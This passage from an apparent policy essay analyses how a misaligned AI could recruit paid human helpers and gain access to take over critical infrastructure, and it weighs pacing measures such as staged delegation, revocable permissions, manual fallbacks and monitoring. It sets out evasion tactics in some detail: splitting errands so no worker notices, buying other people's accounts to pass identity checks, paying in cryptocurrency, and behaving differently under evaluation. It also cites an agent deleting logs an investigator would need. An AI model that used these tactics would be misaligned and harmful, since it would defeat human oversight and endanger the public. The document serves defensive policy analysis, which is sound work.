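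An AI could also divide a job so that nobody has anything suspicious to notice. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, describes a hypothetical agent trying to learn someone's daily routine. It pays several strangers to observe one ordinary fact each, and only the agent puts the facts together. Often the AI would not need to divide the job, because much of what it wanted done would be legal. For example, data centre technicians install machines for customers they have never met, and an accountant who registers a small company has no crime to report.

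Secrecy gets harder as the number of helpers grows. Suppose each helper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a report that would expose the plan if the police investigated it. If they investigate every report, the AI has a 99% chance of staying hidden with ten helpers, a 37% chance with 1,000, and almost no chance with 10,000. But if they dismiss 99 of every 100 reports, because a man's account of being paid €9 to walk in circles gives them little to investigate, the AI has a 90% chance of staying hidden even with 10,000 helpers.

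A good deal therefore depends on whether anyone connects the reports. The marketplace is best placed to connect them, because it can see all of an agent's listings, while each worker sees only one. It would have to track accounts and payments instead of names, since one account in the February sample used three names. An agent could spread its errands over several sites, although the two rivals that YeckehZaare checked were too small to be much use in May, and one still had no open listings in August.

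The agent also creates evidence when it checks that people have done the work. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of listings asked for photographs and 27% for video. An investigator who found one worker might learn a good deal from the photographs or video that worker had sent.

As with the hacked Amazon warehouse, splitting up the work among people helps a misaligned AI much more with sabotage than with raising an army, because people who spend months assembling something large together will talk.

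### What still limits an AI that relies on people

The AI needs money to pay people. A thousand errands at $25 each would cost $25,000, which an AI that succeeded at theft or trading could afford. Paying $25 a day to the tens of millions of people who may be needed to sustain AI would cost at least $250 million a day. Even small sums can be an obstacle, as when Claude Mythos 5 could not pay for a phone number. According to JURIST, RentAHuman settled payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which banks can block. Mehta and Deshkumar found 13 listings priced in cryptocurrency, and payments in it are harder to block.

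Identity checks make it harder for an AI to open a bank account or rent a server in its own name, but it can use somebody else's name. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for people who want to do AI training work at European rates. Several of the abusive listings on RentAHuman were attempts to buy accounts or get people to pass identity checks. The checks therefore make anonymity more expensive more than they prevent it. RentAHuman also seems to check workers when it should be checking whoever hires them. It refused to offer jobs to a JURIST writer who had signed up from Iran, and 31% of the listings that YeckehZaare studied asked workers to prove their identity, while workers had no way to verify who was hiring them.

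Skilled labour is a firmer limit. Liteplo told El País that jobs on the site are basic because the company is concentrating on tasks anyone can do, though people also post work such as security audits. Perhaps a dozen people can safely reconfigure a substation, compared with thousands who can photograph it. Those who can reconfigure it already have well-paid jobs and some idea of what an odd request might mean. If they all refuse, posting the job again would not help. The AI could coach an unskilled helper through an earpiece, but that person would still have to get into the substation.

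Trust may be the hardest thing for a misaligned AI to get from human helpers. A worker taking a risk will want the money before doing the job, while the AI will want proof of the work before paying. For a legal errand, a marketplace can solve this by holding the payment until the job is done, but no reputable company will do that for a crime. Neither side could sue if the other broke the deal. An AI could build trust by paying promptly for months of harmless work, but this would be slow and leave records, and the helper could still go to the police after the first dangerous request.

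## Pacing deployment into critical systems

Pacing means deliberately setting how fast, and on what conditions, people put AI into critical systems, such as power grids and payment systems, whose failure or capture would do grave harm. It directly controls only the access that people grant. An AI with enough access of its own could succeed with few human helpers, but one with little access might make up for it with helpers, which complicates the case for pacing.

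### A simple model

Suppose a misaligned AI needs resources *R* to take over. It has granted access *G*, acquired access *T* and help from people *H*. It can succeed only if

*G* + *T* + *H* ≥ *R*.

All the numbers below are invented. Let *R* be 100 points. Cautious people grant AI 10 points of access, and people who delegate widely grant it 60.

| | *T* | *H* | Total if people are cautious | Total if they delegate widely |
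|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 5 | 5 | 20 (fails) | 70 (fails) |
| Middling AI | 30 | 20 | 60 (fails) | 110 (can succeed) |
| Strong AI | 80 | 60 | 150 (can succeed) | 200 (can succeed) |

The weak AI fails under either policy. The strong AI has 140 points before anyone grants it anything, so withholding access doesn't stop it. Pacing changes the outcome only for the middling AI, which with these numbers means any AI that can get at least 40 points but less than 90 by itself and through helpers.

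Keeping a manual fallback raises *R*. If engineers can still drive to the substations and work the switches by hand, an AI that has captured the control software must also find a way to stop the engineers. If this raises *R* to 130, the middling AI fails even when people delegate widely. If better fallbacks raised *R* to 160, pacing would also work against the strong AI, which it could not stop at the lower values of *R*. The strong AI would succeed under wide delegation but fail under cautious delegation, where it has only 150 points.

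*R* also depends on the outcome. If a regional blackout needs only 40 points, the middling AI can cause one with the 50 it gets without permission, even under the cautious policy that would prevent it from taking over.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out detection. An AI that uses access it was given looks like it is doing its job, but it can be caught if it steals passwords or recruits helpers. Suppose each 10 points that the strong AI gets without permission carries a 10% risk of discovery, and discovery ends the attempt. If people have granted it 60 points, it needs 40 more and has a 66% chance of getting them unnoticed. If they have granted it 10, it needs 90 more and its chance falls to 39%. So pacing can help somewhat even against a strong AI, if someone is monitoring it.

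Time also matters, because the AI must hold all the access and help it needs at once. Companies change passwords and rebuild machines, and helpers lose interest. If an AI needed 90 points to succeed, and each month it gained 10 but lost a fifth of its total, it would level off at 50. This favours the defenders if they do such maintenance regularly. If they don't, it favours an AI that can finish in an afternoon.

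The biggest simplification is adding up different kinds of access, since fifty stolen bank logins don't give an AI control of a substation. An AI must meet all four of RAND's requirements to cause extinction, so excelling at one can't make up for lacking another. If a takeover requires control of a system that has no substitute, keeping AI out of that system could do more to prevent the takeover than halving AI's access everywhere else.

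The three sources are also not independent. An agent with permission to read e-mail may find passwords there, or learn which employee is in debt. Taking away 10 points of granted access could therefore reduce a misaligned AI's total by more than 10 points.

### Policy options

**Keeping AI out of named systems** sets *G* to zero where it would matter most. The AI 2027 team and its critics already agree that current AIs should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons or data centres. The boundary is hard to draw. A ban on all AI in power grids would include small trained models that can only balance loads. If the ban covered only control rooms, it would miss an agent in the billing office that can reach the controllers through an engineer's account.

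It would make more sense to ban general-purpose models from any machine with a route into the control network. To keep some of the benefits, CISA and its partner agencies suggest that a plant send data out for an AI to analyse, without giving the AI a standing connection back in.

**Delegation in stages** raises *G* gradually. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving agents more access and autonomy in phases, and taking them back after failures. A water company might let an AI predict pump failures, then recommend settings, then adjust one pump within fixed limits. CISA's guidance also recommends that operators test AI on purpose-built equipment, then on realistic systems that serve no customers, and then on live ones.

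Passing these tests is good evidence of competence but weak evidence of good intentions, for the same reason that 10,000 correct small orders were. The Australian guidance itself warns that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. Stages are still useful because they limit what an AI can do at each point and give researchers time to find problems. A company should also move an AI back a stage when the supplier replaces the model, because the earlier test results came from the old model.

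**Narrow and revocable permissions** lower *G*, and often *T* as well, by giving an agent less access to build on. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. Somebody outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which an investigator would need. An agent that could only install approved updates could not have deleted them.

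The guidance recommends issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them, and checking its authority at every request instead of once at the start. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs. CISA also wants operators to record an AI's actions under its own identity. This would let them revoke an agent's access without locking out an employee, which is hard when the two share an account.

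**Using several suppliers** divides *G* between models. Stein warns that one bad update to a widely used model could cause simultaneous failures across financial systems or infrastructure. If three unrelated models each held 20 of the 60 points, a middling AI would have 70 points, short of the 100 it needs.

But as in the example of the ten banks, using more suppliers raises the chance that at least one model is misaligned, and a single misaligned model could cause the 40-point blackout. It seems worth accepting more of these smaller disasters to make a takeover less likely, provided they are survivable. Using more suppliers no longer protects against takeover if the models cooperate or share a flaw.

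**Maintained human operation** is the manual fallback that raises *R*. CISA's guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. It recommends having a way to revert to manual control or older automation, and training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

A company could run its control room without AI for one day a month. This would keep the staff in practice and reveal any job that only the AI can still do. It would also make managers more willing to switch off a suspect AI, because they would know what to expect. The fallback has to be separate, though. A manual mode that operators reach by logging in to the usual software would be of little use if the AI controlled that software.

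**Monitoring agent tools** helps regulators estimate *G*, though it does not change any term in the model. Stein's trial with UK financial authorities tracked public tools that let agents make payments. Such tools can give early warning of features that AI companies later add to their apps. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its app and eight months before OpenAI did. Regulators might get similar notice of tools for moving deposits, which Stein fears could let many agents withdraw money at once and cause a bank run.

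The method misses private tools, so Stein also suggests monitoring which tools critical organisations use. A regulator could require these organisations to report the tools they use.

Bollinger and colleagues also propose monitoring agents from the outside. The experts they interviewed had most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, because an agent that depends on such a model must contact one of them whenever it reasons. An agent that does far more than its task requires is also a warning sign. Outsiders would see much less of an AI that ran entirely on its own computers. Many of the most useful records belong to the AI companies, so outside monitoring may need a law that gives investigators access.

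### Laws, guidance and agreements

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These systems are allowed, but their suppliers and operators must meet requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the postponement became law on 27 July 2026.

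The category is also narrower than it sounds. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples based on draft guidelines:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Adjusting traffic lights in response to traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals |
| Spotting anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns or grid stability | Warning a control centre of a likely power cut, as one safeguard among several |
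| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Watching a power grid's networks for hackers |

The Commission even leaves out a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. It accepts that bad forecasts could affect the grid's stability, but reasons that the link between the system and any harm is not direct.

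This is a reasonable way to sort systems by the harm they would do if they malfunctioned, but it is less suited to misalignment because it depends on what a system is for rather than what it could access. An AI that monitors a grid's networks for hackers falls outside the category, yet that role would be very useful to a misaligned AI, which would see the traffic and decide which intrusions to report. An ordinary office agent with an engineer's password would also fall outside it. The Act will therefore slow some of the delegation that matters, but it does not generally limit AI's access to infrastructure.

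Official guidance on industrial control systems is stricter but voluntary. CISA and its partners say operators should limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, and that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also tell operators to demand that equipment makers disclose any built-in AI and let customers turn it off. This would help a utility that might otherwise acquire a language model through a routine upgrade.

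The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Yet they begin their guidance by saying that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical work. Some organisations were evidently already using agents for higher-risk tasks before the agencies published this advice.

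For military AI, the main development is an understanding between the United States and China. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him giving a broader version, in which humans would be involved in any military decision that AI makes. The difference matters because a rule about major operations might allow an AI to choose individual targets once a war had begun.

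*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement is also much less than a shared system of regulation. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the two leaders differ on such a system.

A narrower precedent dates from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that, according to Biden's national security adviser, neither country had been about to hand that decision to AI. Countries can make such promises most easily before any of them wants to do what the promise rules out.

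Checking compliance would be hard, because a missile battery looks the same from a satellite whether an officer or a program gives the order. The word "involved" is also weak, because it covers an officer who has 30 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an AI, using a map the AI drew. In the model, the agreement would lower *G* for weapons but do little about *H* if the AI could deceive the officer.

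### Lost benefits, rivals and weaker defences

Pacing can be expensive. Suppose a grid company would save €40 million a year by letting an AI run its network, so waiting three years would cost €120 million. If there is a 2% chance that the AI is misaligned and would do €10 billion of damage in that time, the expected damage is €200 million, which seems to justify waiting.

But waiting prevents the damage only if the AI is neither harmless nor unstoppable. If the chance of that is one in four, waiting prevents an expected €50 million of damage and costs more than twice as much. These figures are invented too, but they show why someone who thinks most misaligned AIs would be one or the other might reasonably oppose pacing.

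But companies can often get much of the benefit without handing over control. CISA's guidance gives the example of an operator that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. An AI can make such predictions with read-only access to data. If the grid company could get three quarters of its savings this way, waiting to hand over control would cost it €30 million, less than the €50 million of damage that waiting would prevent. This works less well where the benefit comes from speed, as in balancing a grid second by second, though narrow automation already does much of that.

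Competitors that deploy AI without waiting are a harder problem in some sectors than in others. MIRI argues in its essay, using the example of two trading firms, that careful organisations lose to careless ones. A bank could lose customers to a competitor whose AI approves loans in seconds. But most households can't choose which company runs the wires to their street, so a careful grid operator is at little risk of losing customers to a careless one. Where firms compete, regulation can protect the careful ones, at least within one country.

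Rivalry between countries is different, especially in defence, where an army that waits for human approval might lose to one that doesn't. Bessent said the understanding with China had nothing to do with competition, but in a war, a side that thought human approval was slowing it down would be strongly tempted to break the understanding. Governments could at least reduce that temptation by building forces that can survive a first strike, which would give them time to wait for a human decision.

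Pacing could also weaken defences if it kept utilities from using AI to find their own security flaws. In the model, a total ban might cut *G* by 20 points and raise *T* by 30, leaving everyone less safe. In separate guidance for cyber defenders, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) accepts that AI can significantly improve security, but adds that a poorly governed system can open new routes for attackers, for example by having too much access.

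Searching for flaws needs little access, because a utility can give the AI a copy of its software. Responding to intruders within seconds is riskier, because an AI that can disconnect any machine to stop an intruder can also disconnect one that the grid needs. A utility might let the AI isolate office computers by itself but require an engineer's approval to cut off anything that controls equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate advises increasing autonomy only as confidence and methods of assurance mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. That is sensible if attackers improve slowly, but in 2026 better models became available to them quickly.

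### Handing control to a more capable AI later

Another objection is that waiting might make the eventual handover more dangerous. In the model, people can safely delegate widely to the weak AI, which would have only 70 of the 100 points it needs. If they wait for the middling AI and then delegate just as widely, that AI would have 110. On this view, it would be better to hand over control while AI is still too weak to abuse it, and to learn from the AI's mistakes.

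However, companies keep upgrading their models, and the new model normally gets the old one's accounts and permissions. A grid company that delegated widely to the weak AI would soon have the middling AI running its network anyway. By then the company might also have dismissed the engineers who could run the network by hand, and *R* might have fallen from 100 to 80. Early delegation avoids a sudden handover to a more capable AI only if the company revokes the AI's access before each upgrade, which gets harder as it grows dependent on the AI.

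The point about learning is more persuasive, because a weak misaligned AI may be bad at hiding, and its failures could reveal problems that a stronger one would conceal. But people can learn from such failures without giving the AI control of a national grid. They could test it on one pumping station with a manual override, or in a convincing simulation. Researchers learned a good deal from the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, although nobody had put those models in charge of any infrastructure.

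Ending a long ban all at once would be a mistake, because companies that had missed out on savings for years would be eager to delegate everything immediately. Raising *G* in small steps avoids this, as long as each step depends on evidence about the AI and not just on the date.

How long limited integration constrains a misaligned AI depends on how much people strengthen their defenses in the meantime. Under cautious delegation, the middling AI is 40 points short of what it needs. Suppose newer models can get 15 more points each year by themselves and through helpers, while better security and fallbacks raise *R* by 10. The gap then shrinks by 5 points a year and lasts eight years. It would last only four years if *R* rose by 5 points a year, and would never close if *R* rose by 15.
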